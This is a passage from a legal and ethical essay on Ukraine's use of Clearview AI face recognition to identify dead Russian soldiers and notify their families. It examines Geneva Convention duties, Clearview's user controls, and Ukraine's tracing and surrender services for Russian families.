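The Red Cross commentary on Article 17 of the First Convention, which Biggerstaff does not discuss, provides a more direct objection to publication. It advises that a party which photographs the dead to identify them must not make the pictures public or use them for propaganda, and that showing them to the family requires sensitivity. The First Convention covers soldiers who die in battle, so the objection applies to Ukraine even though these men were never prisoners. On this reading, even if an official lawfully took a photograph for a face search, posting it could be a violation.

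Even if publication was unlawful, it was probably not a war crime. Gureghian Hall (2025), in *The war crime of outrages against the personal dignity of the dead*, explains that a person commits a war crime against the dead mainly by despoiling bodies or treating them in a humiliating or degrading way. Failure to search for the dead, bury them or return them is generally a breach by the state, not a crime by an individual. However, the International Criminal Court's definition of humiliating treatment includes dead victims, who need not be aware of the humiliation.

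Santini thinks publishing a picture is unlikely to be a crime by itself. Courts in Germany, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands have convicted people over photographs of the war dead, including some whom nobody could link to mutilating the bodies. The defendants had generally posed with the bodies or mocked them, for example by smiling and making a victory sign. Yet in most of these cases, by her account, the humiliation lay in exposing the dead to public view, which weakens Biggerstaff's distinction between a picture and the act it records. A plain picture of a face, posted so that relatives can recognise it, is still very different from a trophy photograph.

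### The official route for a death notice

The Geneva Conventions provide for news of a soldier's death to reach his family through his own state. In this war, the Ukrainian authorities holding a Russian's body would record what they knew and send it to Ukraine's National Information Bureau, an office that each side must set up when war breaks out. The bureau would send the information to the Central Tracing Agency, the Red Cross body that passes information about prisoners and the dead between warring states. The Agency would forward it to Russia's bureau, which should then tell the family. Ukraine must also send a death certificate or an authenticated list of the dead, along with half of the man's identity disc, any will, and belongings of sentimental value.

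The ICRC's Central Tracing Agency grew out of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, when the two countries' postal systems stopped exchanging mail and the Red Cross carried letters between prisoners and their families. *The transmission of information by the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency* (Klein-Kelly, Loehner and Milosevic Lepotic, 2024) reports that the Agency's First World War archive holds information on two million people. In 2022 the Agency opened a special bureau for the war between Russia and Ukraine, the first of its kind since the Gulf Wars.

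Klein-Kelly and colleagues, who all work for the Red Cross, also explain that the news goes through the state because the Third Convention presumes that a state has a relationship with its soldiers' families, who may expect information and support from it. The Agency helps families directly mainly when the state's help doesn't reach them, for instance because they live in another country or have had to flee.

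Sending the news through the dead man's own state could also catch a false match from a face search. A Russian personnel office could notice that the man identified was alive and serving in another unit, whereas his mother might have no way to check.

The system for notifying families depends on the dead man's state passing on the news, and Russia was hiding its losses. A notice could be handled correctly until it reached Moscow and still never get to the family. This is the best argument for Ukraine's decision to write to families directly.

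### Whether Ukraine could write to families directly

According to the reports Biggerstaff relies on, Ukrainian forces contacted families without going through the Agency. He calls this "arguably a technical violation" of Article 16. Ukrainian officials replied that they had to get around Russian disinformation, so in their view they were following the spirit of the Convention, if not its letter.

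Biggerstaff finds some support for the messages in the Red Cross commentary, which allows transmission to be suspended when information is "repeatedly (mis)used for propaganda purposes". He also quotes the next part of the passage, which leaves that decision to the Agency and not to the state that holds the bodies. Ukraine could have asked the Agency to bypass Moscow, but the commentary did not authorize Ukraine to decide this alone.

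According to the *Note on the National Information Bureau*, the Agency may also suspend sending information to a family's state to protect people, and then inform the family directly if it considers that this would harm nobody. This mattered in Russia, where some families feared trouble with the authorities over any contact with Ukrainians, a risk that a volunteer writing to a mother on VKontakte could hardly judge.

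The commentary's reference to propaganda also fits awkwardly with Ukraine's position, because a passage about keeping information out of propaganda does little to justify using that information in a psychological operation.

Besides objecting to the lack of an intermediary, Graf and Neumann find nothing in the Conventions, the commentaries or relevant state practice to suggest that a party should contact the relatives of enemy dead or send them pictures of corpses. In their view, the rules exist to protect the dignity of the dead and to give relatives accurate news without causing them unnecessary pain.

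Their argument from silence is a weak case against direct contact, because a treaty that describes one route does not necessarily forbid another. If Ukraine had sent a man's details through its bureau and also written to his mother, it is hard to see which words of Article 16 it would have broken. Neither analysis establishes whether Ukraine reported the same deaths through both channels. Customary law also requires each party to give families any information it has about relatives reported missing, a rule neither analysis discusses. An Information Bureau must also answer enquiries, including those from relatives, unless the answer would harm the person concerned or the family. A Russian mother who asked Ukraine about her son was therefore normally entitled to a reply.

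Their argument from purpose is better, at least against the photographs, because a sender can leave them out. If a mother doubts the news, the sender can first offer a document or describe a tattoo, then let her decide whether to see more.

Biggerstaff argues that it is difficult to conclude with reasonable confidence that Ukraine acted in bad faith and only pretended to care about the families, because Russia had reportedly sought to conceal its casualties and abandoned bodies on the battlefield. That seems right, but the campaign had two declared goals, and the humanitarian one could be sincere while the other was propaganda. Good faith also does not show that Ukraine used a lawful route or sent a lawful message.

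Russia's conduct does not release Ukraine from its duties, because states must respect the Geneva Conventions even when the enemy does not. Biggerstaff leaves open whether the unusual facts excuse Ukraine's departure from the treaty. He adds that his legal conclusions do not make the photographs appropriate.

### The families' human rights

Graf and Neumann also apply the European Convention on Human Rights, beginning with Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. They conclude that the photographs probably do not violate it. The cases in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation involved people who had witnessed a relative's death, when the death itself amounted to torture. The ICRC describes a somewhat wider body of law, in which courts have sometimes accepted that the treatment of a corpse caused relatives inhuman or degrading suffering, if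 that suffering differed in nature from their grief at the death. Those decisions concern the treatment of the body itself, however, rather than pictures of it.

Their main argument rests on Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, which also protects a person's psychological integrity. They argue that sending someone a picture of a relative's mutilated corpse as part of information warfare does enough psychological damage to violate this right. A state can sometimes justify interfering with the right, but it needs a legal basis, and they find none in Ukrainian or international law. Unlike the rules on notification, this argument treats the coercive purpose as part of the wrong.

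They acknowledge that the Court has decided no sufficiently similar case. The closest case Santini discusses concerns a French magazine that published a photograph of a prefect's body after his violent death. The Court found that publication in a widely distributed magazine had intensified the family's trauma. The finding supports the claim that a picture can add to the harm relatives suffer from the death itself. But the case was about the limits of press freedom within France, while the Russian families were in a country at war with the state that sent the pictures.

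That difference could defeat the whole claim. A state owes Convention rights to people within its jurisdiction, and a mother in Siberia was neither on Ukrainian territory nor in Ukrainian custody. She would have to persuade a court that a message can bring its recipient within the sender's jurisdiction. Graf and Neumann expressly set aside both this problem and the problem of evidence. If volunteers in the IT Army sent the picture, she would also have to show that Ukraine was responsible for what they did. States can also partly suspend Article 8 in wartime, but not Article 3. The argument explains well why the photographs wronged the families, but a court might dismiss the case before considering it.

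### A lawful match in an unlawful message

Suppose a face search correctly identifies a dead Russian, and a tattoo confirms the match. Ukraine must record his name and send it through its Information Bureau. If his mother asks what happened to him, Ukraine should normally tell her. If officials write to her unasked and bypass the bureau, they arguably breach Article 16. If they attach a photograph of his corpse to turn her against the war, they also go against the Red Cross commentary and, on Graf and Neumann's view, violate her right to private and family life.

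The AI output is the same match in every case, and producing it was lawful. The cases differ in how the message is sent, what is attached and whether the relative asked for it, all of which officials decide after the search has ended. A supplier that asked only whether Ukraine could lawfully identify the dead would be told yes, but would learn nothing about the message that followed.

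## How Clearview AI controlled what Ukraine did with its matches

Clearview asked its Ukrainian users to promise to obey the law, and it also placed controls on their use of the software. Ton-That described these controls in an interview that The Record published in May 2022. Staff checked that each user was a government official and trained them to use the software. Users had to verify their device as well as enter a password. Before each search, they entered a case number and a type of crime. Each agency had an administrator who could see who was searching and why, audit the searches and remove users. Clearview could also cut off access because it ran the software as a cloud service.

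Clearview's other users, most of them American police, also had to complete training and give a case number and a reason, according to Reuters. These controls address risks in police work, such as an officer looking up a neighbour or arresting the wrong man. Ton-That gave a similar example of a wartime danger, in which someone photographs a stranger, decides that he is a Russian traitor and detains him on bad information. The death notices were a different problem, because well-trained officials could send them deliberately and with a correct match.

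### Ton-That's answers about propaganda

The Record asked Ton-That whether it had occurred to him that the IT Army would use the technology to notify families as propaganda. He cited the officials' assurance that this was not their procedure. (The published transcript places them "in the Russian government", almost certainly an editing error for "Ukrainian", since he then says that Clearview gives Russians no access.) He added that it was wartime and "Those things can happen."

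Ton-That's standard was that users should tell families "in a humane way". That rules out some messages, but a short, kind one with no photograph could pass even if it was sent to turn a mother against the war. This line is defensible, since the photographs were much harder to justify than the news itself. But Ton-That gave no sign that anyone at Clearview had looked at the messages, and he seems to have taken the officials' word for how they wrote them.

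Their assurance covered only the IT Army's procedure, which was less than he suggested. The digital ministry's own notices also had two purposes. Fedorov had said so on CNN three days before the article appeared, and he had not denied that his side sent gruesome photographs.

Clearview could have learned of the coercive purpose even earlier. *Facial Recognition in War Contexts* (Espindola, 2023) cites a *Washington Post* article of 3 March 2022 about Ukraine posting graphic images of the war online. Its headline said Ukraine hoped the campaign would sow dissent against Putin and that it "probably violates the Geneva Conventions". The defence ministry started using Clearview nine days later.

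The interviewer also asked whether Clearview had revoked any Ukrainian access over improper use. It had not. Ton-That said that the agencies' administrators could remove individual users, and that Clearview would cut off an agency only for "an egregious amount of abuse". He did not give an example. The word "amount" suggests that he had in mind many bad searches by many users, and it is hard to apply to a single policy that an agency carries out as intended. (A supplier can set a different threshold, as Microsoft did when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit because of how the unit used them.)

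Espindola, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, would probably call the messages egregious. He describes the effort to distress and anger families as psychological warfare, "in flagrant violation of the Geneva Conventions". Attacking a soldier removes a threat that he poses, but these families had done little, if anything, to encourage the war, and the senders were using their suffering to mobilise other people. Ton-That had told Reuters in March that he would not want the technology used to violate the Conventions. By that standard, he would have had a reason to act if he agreed with Espindola, but much less reason if he accepted Biggerstaff's finding of an arguable technical breach.

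Espindola also objects to letting a company settle such a disagreement. When a firm decides what counts as egregious, its decision affects people who never chose the firm and can hardly restrain it. He calls this a legitimacy deficit and would prefer a collective decision. That is a sensible demand for Ukrainians worried about surveillance, but a collective decision would have done little for a mother in Siberia, who had no vote in Ukraine and whose own government was hiding the deaths. Clearview was one of the few parties outside the war that could have put a condition on how the matches were used.

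### What each control could detect

The hardest case for these controls is when an official sends a soldier's mother a truthful notice, based on a correct match, in order to cause dissent.

| Control | What it reveals | Would it detect the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting and secure login | Whether the user is an official | No, because an official sent it |
| Training | Whether users can check a match | No, unless the trainer asks what the match is for |
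| Case number and crime type | The stated reason for the search | No, because the user fills in the form before the search |
| Administrator's audit | Who searched, and the stated reason | Only if the administrator looks beyond the search record |
| Clearview's power to revoke access | Nothing by itself | No, but it could prevent further searches |

Suppose a police officer photographs an unidentified body. On the search form, he enters a case number and whatever type of crime his agency uses for the enemy dead. He does not yet know the man's name. The search leads to a profile on VKontakte, and a tattoo confirms the match. The police could now pass the name to Ukraine's National Information Bureau, telephone the family, or send the mother a picture of the corpse with an appeal to protest. His entries on the form would be the same in every case, because he completed it before anyone made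 that choice. Whoever sends the picture might also work for another agency and never have run a search.

A crime type is more informative in ordinary police work, where a match usually feeds into an investigation and a court may later examine how the police used it, but few of the dead soldiers would have had a trial. Clearview could have required a second form after each match, asking who had received the name and what the sender had attached, but Ton-That did not mention one. Officials could have lied on such a form, but Clearview would then have had a clear breach to act on.

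An administrator can catch an officer who disobeys the agency's orders, such as one who looks up a former girlfriend. But the digital ministry's notices carried out a policy its own minister had announced, so an honest administrator there could have read every search record, known what the notices were for, and found nothing to report.

Training helped both purposes. Checking a tattoo keeps a family from being wrongly told that a relative has died, and it also makes the sender more believable. Clearview's employees held training calls weekly and sometimes daily, so the calls were probably the company's best chance to find out about the messages. Ton-That told The Washington Post about "oh, wow" moments when Ukrainians saw how many family photos and relationship details a single scan of a corpse could turn up. The company therefore knew that its search led to relatives as well as to a name.

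Vetting did more to keep out the IT Army, because its volunteers could not register. But an official could run a search and give a volunteer the name, and the log would show only an authorised user. Clearview had also been careless about access before the war. According to BuzzFeed News, the company emailed police in Green Bay to point out an "Invite User" button that could give any officer access, although Clearview's stated rules required a supervisor's permission.

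Ton-That told openDemocracy that everyone with access learned to use the technology "safely and responsibly". The site replied that such safeguards would be "quickly abandoned in the heat of battle". That may have happened at checkpoints, but an official sending death notices could follow Clearview's search procedure exactly and still send a mother the photograph.

### The written terms

Clearview's written rules covered more conduct than its controls did. An October 2020 version of its *Code of Conduct* restricted the app to "legitimate law enforcement and security purposes" and banned any use that "contributes to harassment, stalking, cyberstalking, threats, abuse or bullying". Because of the word "contributes", the ban could cover what a user does after a search. Clearview could have argued that an official broke this rule by sending a mother an unsolicited photograph of her son's body.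 The argument is weaker for a single unwelcome message without a picture.

It is unclear whether Ukraine accepted these exact rules. Clearview AI's *Terms of Service* (2020) allowed a separate contract to change or replace them, and no contract with Ukraine seems to be public.

The City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026), a Florida city's plan to renew its Clearview subscription, includes the company's terms of March 2026. These still ban harassment, but they give a smaller range of customers more freedom. In 2020 Clearview also accepted fraud investigators at banks and shops as customers. Now it serves only government agencies and their contractors, who may search for "official government purposes", including national security and intelligence, and may "use and distribute" information from the results for official use. A ministry's psychological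 operation would seem to be allowed, unless Clearview objected under other clauses that require customers to obey international law and to act proportionately and in the public interest.

One clause bars customers from giving search results about US residents to people who live in Russia, which US data rules list as a "Country of Concern". The clause would not stop a message to a Russian mother about her Russian son, but it shows that a face search company can restrict who receives results when it has a reason to.

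### Choosing a side

Ton-That told The Record that "what we can control as Clearview is giving access to the right people." He offered the software to Ukraine but not to Russia, and said he wanted the company to be aligned with democratic countries. In *Every photo in the World Wide Web is a clue* (2023), an interview with Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, he said that Clearview had never worked with the Russians and never would.

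There is a good case for choosing customers this way, because it is far easier to see which country invaded the other than to follow thousands of matches through a foreign bureaucracy. But a country with a just cause can still use a wrongful method. Espindola accepts that Ukraine was defending itself, and that this could justify searching Russians' photographs without their consent, but he rejects the messages. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, told Reuters in March 2022 that nobody can control what people do with such a system after it enters a war. Clearview could in fact close accounts, but he was nearly right about the matches. He also thought that identifying the dead was probably the least dangerous use of face recognition in war, which shows that even a critic could miss what would follow a match.

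Clearview also had an interest in keeping Ukraine as a customer. After *The New York Times* revealed the size of its collection in 2020, Clearview faced lawsuits, fines and orders to stop copying photographs. Bergengruen reports that it was eager to supply Ukraine for free to showcase an effective use of its technology. The World Socialist Web Site (2022), in an article hostile to the campaign, quotes Ton-That telling the *Post* that the work was a "good example for other parts of the US government". A year later he told Ukrinform that Clearview was considering Ukraine as a test site for new products.

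Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem* describes a 2026 order of $78,750 for five Clearview licences for a US Army special forces command, or $15,750 each. No public evidence ties that order to the company's work in Ukraine. But Clearview would have lost some of its best publicity if it had closed a Ukrainian agency's accounts in 2022, and it also judged whether abuse had become egregious.

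### Whether emergency use became permanent

Privacy groups criticised the partnership within weeks. Privacy International's *The Clearview/Ukraine partnership* (2022) said that no human tragedy seemed off-limits to surveillance companies that wanted to "sanitise their image". The activist Evan Greer, whom Espindola quotes, accused such companies of exploiting the crisis to normalise invasive software.

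Wired's *In Ukraine, Identifying the Dead Comes at a Human Rights Cost* (2023) argued that care for the dead had given face recognition a "humanitarian pretext". Families did get real news, so the complaint was that this help made the technology look better than it was and drew attention away from its other uses. Wired cited an early interview in which Fedorov said most uses would not be public and called the identification of dead and captured Russians a "sneak peek". By November 2023, though, Ukrainian officials had described many of the other uses to Bergengruen, and some, such as finding abducted children, were easier to defend than the messages.

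So far, the evidence supports the prediction that Ukraine would not give the software up. The number of agencies using it rose from five in April 2022 to 14 a year later and 18 by November 2023. By then the State Bureau of Investigation was also using it to identify drug dealers, and the bureau's head of IT called it "an integral part of our work". Fedorov named customs and banking as other areas where it could be used. This shows emergency use spreading into ordinary policing, but because it all happened during the war, it doesn't show what Ukraine will do in peacetime. Tetiana Avdieieva, a human rights lawyer in Kyiv, feared that the authorities could later use such services to persecute activists. Espindola adds that institutions are weakest just after a war, and that Ukraine's were not strong before this one: in 2021 the World Justice Project scored the country 0.33 out of 1 for absence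 of corruption.

In reply, Ton-That compared Clearview to Google, since both search public pages. He told Ukrinform that Clearview preserves privacy because officials use it after an event and do not watch people constantly. He also said that governments should regulate the technology by law. The comparison has not satisfied regulators, several of whom have declared its data collection illegal. In October 2026 Clearview was still fighting a British fine, arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

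His better reply was that the software had helped people. Police told him they had used it to identify more than a thousand Ukrainians who had lost their documents, and a missing man who remembered nothing about himself. These are strong reasons to supply Ukraine, but they don't justify doing so without conditions, because a ban on sending families photographs of corpses would not have interfered with any of that work.

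Ton-That also stressed that Clearview could take its software back, while NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, he said, cannot do so once it has sold to the wrong government. Espindola answers that corporate assurances are weak at best. Poulson reports in *Green Berets are now using Clearview AI's facial recognition* that Ton-That resigned in December 2024, and an interview he gave in 2022 does not bind his successors. Under the 2026 terms, Clearview may respond to a complaint about misuse with "any (or no) action" it considers appropriate.

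## Ukraine's tracing services for Russian families

Besides writing to Russian families, Ukraine ran services that took enquiries from them. These services gave much the same news (that a man was dead, that he was a prisoner, or that his fate was unknown), but in most cases a relative had asked for it.

### "Look for Your Own"

Ukraine's interior ministry started "Look for Your Own" in the first days of the invasion. Its manager, Andrusiv, explained why in a post for the Kennan Institute, an American centre for research on the region. On 27 February 2022 the ministry tried to arrange with Russian commanders to exchange prisoners and hand over bodies. The commanders expected to finish the war within days and saw no need to get their men back. The prisoners had no phones, so they could not tell their families where they were. The ministry decided to publish what it knew, including photographs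 and videos to help relatives recognise the many dead it could not name. Russia's internet regulator blocked the website the next day, but the project's Telegram channel grew to 700,000 subscribers, 90% of them in Russia.

Russian families sent more than 12,000 requests. Staff gave relatives information about 217 prisoners and dead soldiers, fewer than one for every 50 requests.

Andrusiv called the project exclusively humanitarian in reply to a *Washington Post* article which implied that it might violate the Geneva Conventions, so he had a reason to put it strongly. Some of his own details suggest that it was not exclusively humanitarian. In most of the videos, he wrote, the prisoners give their names, explain how they got to Ukraine and say briefly what they think of the war. A prisoner's name and face help his mother find him, but his opinion of the war does not, and he can hardly give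 it freely on his captors' camera. The channel also reached far more Russians than the 12,000 who wrote in, though some subscribers were no doubt searching without writing. The staff also found some relatives on social media and contacted them unasked.

The publicity was easier to justify for the dead than for the prisoners. If nobody knows a dead man's name, a picture may be the only way for his family to find him. A prisoner can say who he is, so the ministry could have published a list of names and shown the footage privately to relatives who asked. That would also have been more consistent with the rule that protects prisoners from public curiosity. Andrusiv said the ministry had told all units to treat prisoners with respect, but much of the footage came from social networks, because often only a man's captors had even basic information about him.

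### How much of "I Want to Find" is AI

"I Want to Find" opened in January 2024 under the Coordination Headquarters for the Treatment of Prisoners of War, a Ukrainian state body. It grew out of a surrender hotline for Russian soldiers. Women kept calling it to ask about missing husbands and sons, and staff had received more than 3,000 such requests since the previous summer, according to *Ukrainian chat helps Russian families find soldiers who were captured or killed* (Drozd, 2024).

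A relative fills in a form through a website or a Telegram bot, giving the man's name, a photograph and any tattoos or scars. In UNN's *I want to find*, Vitalii Matviienko, the hotline's spokesman, says the chatbot then searches the Ukrainian databases, looking for captives in the prisoner database and for missing men in official open sources. He says information on the dead comes through "other channels". Drozd describes human operators who run the details through several databases and answer that the man is dead, captured or not on record. Both descriptions could be right if the bot collects the details and staff check the result.

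None of this requires AI. A Telegram chatbot doesn't need a language model; it can be a simple program that asks fixed questions and stores the answers, and no public description of the service mentions machine learning. Ukrainian agencies have had face search since 2022, so staff could run a relative's photograph through it, but there seem to be no reports that they do. On the available evidence, "I Want to Find" is a database lookup, so it is not strictly a dual-intent deployment. It still shows what changes when a state gives families the same kind of news, with similarly mixed motives, after they have asked for it.

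### How many families got an answer

By 5 August 2024 the project had received 20,098 inquiries and located 588 men (about 3%), of whom 533 were prisoners and 55 were dead, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New Project Helps Locate and Repatriate Hundreds of Missing Russian Soldiers* (2024). The same article mentions "over 30,000" inquiries and does not explain the difference. Later totals come from The Kyiv Independent's *Over 100,000 Russian families seek missing soldiers through Ukrainian project, Kyiv says* (2025) and UNITED24 Media's *Over 144,000 Russian Families Seek Missing Soldiers* (2025). The later totals count only confirmed prisoners, so the table leaves out the dead.

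| Date | Requests | Confirmed prisoners | Prisoners per 100 requests | Already exchanged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 20,098 | 533 | 2.7 | 100 | UNITED24 Media |
| June 2025 | 100,324 | 2,415 | 2.4 | 1,126 | The Kyiv Independent |
| November 2025 | 144,138 | 3,017 | 2.1 | 1,922 | UNITED24 Media |

The rate of confirmed prisoners has been falling. Between June and November 2025 the project gained 43,814 requests and 602 confirmed prisoners, or about 1.4 per hundred requests. A backlog may be part of the reason. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine says it received 84k missing person requests* (2025) reports that by April 2025 staff had processed only about two-thirds of the requests, some 58,000, and had confirmed that 2,184 men were captured or dead, which is 3.8% of the requests processed. Many of the other men are probably dead, and their bodies have not been recovered. Headlines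 refer to families, but the project counts requests, and two relatives may ask about the same man.

No overall total seems to be available for 2026, only figures for particular groups. LB.ua's *Зростає кількість звернень щодо пошуку іноземців завербованих до лав російської армії* (2026) reports 4,491 requests about foreign recruits in the first seven months of the year, compared with 6,465 in all of 2025. Soldiers under 25 accounted for more than 15% of requests in 2026, up from 8.5% in 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian project says every seventh search request for missing Russian soldier* (2026).

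Families can also turn to the Red Cross. By the end of June 2026 they had asked it to trace 257,000 missing people, according to the ICRC's *Бюро Центрального агентства по розыску МККК* (2026). That figure covers soldiers and civilians in the war as a whole, so it does not show which route Russian families prefer.

### What Ukraine wanted from the families

Matviienko told ABC News that the project was meant to let people in Russia find out at least something about their relatives. In one case, staff discovered that Russia had received a soldier's body six months earlier and never told his family. He said the project was also meant to prompt Russians to put pressure on their own authorities. He had been blunter at the launch, saying that families "not only can, but must go to their authorities and demand" exchanges. He also told ABC News that "I Want to Find" and the surrender hotline aimed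 to keep more Russians from joining the army and to make prisoner exchanges easier.

Ukraine and the family of a Russian prisoner partly want the same thing. By February 2024 Russia had returned more than 3,000 Ukrainian soldiers in exchange for nearly the same number of its own, so a wife who gets her husband onto an exchange list may also bring a Ukrainian home. A mother who received a photograph of her dead son in 2022 could not gain a similar exchange by protesting.

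The project also aims to deter enlistment among people who never contacted the service, and it reaches them partly by publishing what it learns from requests and prisoners. In June 2025 it announced that one motorised rifle brigade had 2,277 missing men, more than any other unit. That autumn it reported that only 2% of the prisoners it had confirmed in October had higher education, and that 42% had joined for money. No study seems to have measured whether such figures deter anyone from enlisting.

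The requests are also useful to the Ukrainian army because relatives often say where a man disappeared. A spokesman for military intelligence helped present the project. In October 2026 the headquarters listed the villages that families had named most often in 1,128 requests about men missing near Lyman, according to Ukrinform's *Коордштаб фіксує різке зростання запитів на пошук зниклих безвісти військових РФ*. A mother who fills in the form to find her son therefore also tells the other side something about his unit's losses, perhaps without realizing it.

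The project also says that 75% of the people who submit requests do not support the war. This is poor evidence of Russian opinion, because those people were answering an enemy state whose help they needed. Relatives may give another audience a different answer. According to CEPA, an American think tank, when Ukrainian bloggers interview prisoners and set up a call home, almost all the wives and mothers asked about the war say they are not interested in politics or do not know who started it.

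### Inviting soldiers to surrender

The tracing service grew out of "I Want to Live", a hotline Ukraine opened in September 2022 for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender. By February 2024 the hotline had received more than 32,000 requests, many of them from relatives, and 260 soldiers had surrendered through it.

A soldier contacts the project by phone, Telegram or its website and receives a place and a time. A small drone leads him from there to the Ukrainian lines, tilting and turning to show the way, according to Командиры Провала's *«Хочу жить»*, an investigation on a Russian-language activist site. The site mentions a drone operator, so a person seems to guide the drone. In 2026 the project released an animated video explaining the steps (Noviny.sk, *Keď sa objaví dron, nemusí útočiť*, 2026). A migrant worker from Tajikistan, a builder and blacksmith who ended up at the front after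 Russian authorities detained him, is among those who have used the project (Azattyq Asia, *«Хочу жить»*).

Ukraine could have left the photograph out of the death notices and still helped the family. An invitation to surrender has no part that could be left out in this way, because surrendering saves the soldier and also removes him from Russia's army.

The invitation also works through fear, since Ukraine's army will keep trying to kill the soldier if he stays. That makes it coercive in the broad sense, but probably not on Wertheimer's account, because Ukraine has the right to fight an invading soldier and a safe way out leaves him better off than he was entitled to be. Most people would approve of the invitation under either definition, so a coercive purpose is not enough to condemn a use. It also matters who is being pressured. The soldier, unlike a bereaved mother, is taking part in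 the war and can end his own danger by accepting.

Since September 2022, Russia has treated voluntary surrender as a separate crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. A video of a prisoner explaining how he surrendered may encourage others to do the same, but it could also become evidence against him after an exchange.

Anonymous figures avoid the danger of exposing any one prisoner, though they may discourage recruits less vividly than a face on a screen would. In October 2026 the project surveyed foreign prisoners from 54 countries who had fought for Russia. Stop Russian Recruiters' *Foreign Citizens in Russia's Army* (2026) reports that 49.2% said they had known before signing that they would fight Ukraine, and 28.0% said they had not. The first figure is more credible than the second, because a prisoner has a reason to tell his captors that he did not know.

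### The danger of contacting the enemy

Russian relatives take a risk when they write to Ukraine. Bohdan Okhrimenko, an official at the headquarters, said in January 2025 that the project's numbers reflected only "those unafraid to contact us" (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Over 50,000 Russians seek MIA through Ukraine’s project, representative says*). Pro-war commentators tell families to stay away from the Ukrainian projects. CEPA also reports that Moscow leaves prisoners off exchange lists when it decides their relatives have shown "ingratitude". A wife who asks for help too loudly could therefore delay her husband's return.

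Pressing the Russian government can be dangerous even for people who have no contact with Ukraine. JAMnews' *Relatives of missing Russian soldiers demand that the state search for them* describes The Missing Regiment, a movement that families founded in the spring of 2026. One member says it neither opposes the war nor criticises the authorities. Pro-government outlets nevertheless portrayed it as a Ukrainian intelligence project, and police in Shakhty questioned its local coordinator about possible terrorism shortly before a small demonstration. These families were doing roughly what Matviienko had said families must do. Russia is responsible for how it treats them, but Ukraine can foresee that treatment. Reports of the launch of "I Want to Find" do not mention any warning to users.

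Keeping quiet also does harm. Irina Krynina, a Russian woman whose husband disappeared in June 2023, found a video of his capture on social media. The Russian defence ministry told her the video meant nothing and kept listing him as missing. The Ukrainian project confirmed within three days that he was a prisoner. She then travelled to Kyiv with her two children, using a holiday in Turkey as cover, and founded an organisation that helps other families search. Her case is unusual, and she later helped present the service to the press, but the problem she met is common. She says Russian authorities have told families that men were dead when they were prisoners in Ukraine. According to an investigation that CEPA cites, more than 25 military units have falsely reported soldiers as absent without leave.

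CEPA argues that a video of a prisoner, or confirmation of a man's remains, is often the only way to make Moscow recognise what happened to him. Krynina's case partly supports this. The public video led her to her husband but did not persuade the ministry. *Ukraine launches chatbot service for relatives of missing Russian troops* (Cyprus Mail, 2024) reports that "I Want to Find" offers relatives a video call with a prisoner to confirm who he is. A private call proves that he is alive without showing him to strangers. But if a blogger records and publishes the call, it exposes both the prisoner and his wife, who may have agreed only because she wanted to see him.

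Ukraine warns its own families about similar services on the Russian side. Ukrinform's *Warning issued over Russian Telegram bot masquerading as help* describes a bot that collects a missing soldier's name, date of birth, photograph, unit and details of how he disappeared. Ukrainian officials said that Russia could use this information for blackmail or disinformation. In January 2026, Ukraine's human rights ombudsman said that Russia was running a psychological operation against prisoners' families through fake volunteer groups (*Росія посилила цілеспрямоване ІПСО проти родин військовополонених і зниклих безвісти!*, 2026). "I Want to Find" collects much the same information as the bot. It has given thousands of families real answers, but a frightened relative cannot tell from the form that the two services differ in this way.

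### Whether asking first removes the coercion

A relative who asks for news avoids most of the shock. She knows an answer may come, has had some time to prepare, and does not open a stranger's message to find a picture of her son's corpse.

Asking first also makes a mistake less likely. An official who starts with an unknown body has to search for one face among billions. A relative supplies a name, a photograph and perhaps a tattoo, and the official only has to check whether that man is in the records. Suppose that staff did use face search, with the same illustrative error rate as before of one false match per million comparisons, on a database of 10,000 prisoners:

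10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01

That is one wrong candidate per hundred searches, compared with 2,000 in a single search of two billion images. Over 144,000 requests, there would still be about 1,440 wrong candidates, but checking names would rule out most of them, and a video call would expose nearly all the rest. A false match to a dead person would remain a serious danger because a video call could not expose it.

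Consent does less to justify the pressure. A woman who asks where her husband is has agreed to hear the answer, but not to campaign for exchanges or provide material for a recruitment warning. Her choice to ask is not entirely free either, since many families turn to Ukraine because their own state tells them nothing. Ukraine did not create that silence, though, and its answer gives her an option she lacked. On Wertheimer's account, this is no more coercive than the settlement offer to the injured patient. The appeal that follows is also partly honest persuasion, because demanding an exchange may get her husband home.

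Ukraine is holding the prisoner, so when it tells his wife that she "must" go to the authorities, she may fear that his treatment, or his place in the next exchange, depends on whether she obeys, even if nobody says so. In this respect she can be under more pressure than a dead man's mother, even though the wife asked for news and the mother did not, because Ukraine can no longer do anything to the mother's son.

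Anastasia Kashevarova, a Russian pro-war blogger, says the projects do set such conditions, and activists ask families to pay, launch drones or protest in return for help. CEPA calls this false, and there seems to be no public evidence for it. If it were true, the service would be coercive even on the narrow definition, since Ukraine would be demanding something in return for news that the families already had a right to. The accusation is probably persuasive in Russia because the fear behind it is reasonable.

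Ukraine could easily reduce that fear by sending the answer without an appeal and saying plainly that a prisoner's treatment does not depend on what his family does next. Many families would still be angry with Moscow for hiding the truth, and some would demand an exchange without prompting.

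## Evacuation warnings in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran

Ukraine could tell a wife that her husband was a prisoner without urging her to protest. An army about to bomb a street cannot so easily separate help from coercion, because telling residents that staying may kill them both gives them a chance to survive and frightens them out of their homes. If the army also wants the street empty for other reasons, even an accurate and well-meant warning will serve those aims.

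An attacker can gain from an empty district. The law of war forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so an army has more freedom to use heavy weapons where it believes few civilians remain. Its ground troops also have fewer civilians in their way. And a government may feel pressure to stop fighting when hundreds of thousands of its citizens have left their homes, jobs and schools.

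Israel has issued evacuation warnings on a very large scale since October 2023, first in Gaza and then in Lebanon and Iran. AI's role in them is less clear than in Ukraine's death notices, and for most of them there is no public evidence that AI was used.

### The duty to warn and the ban on terror

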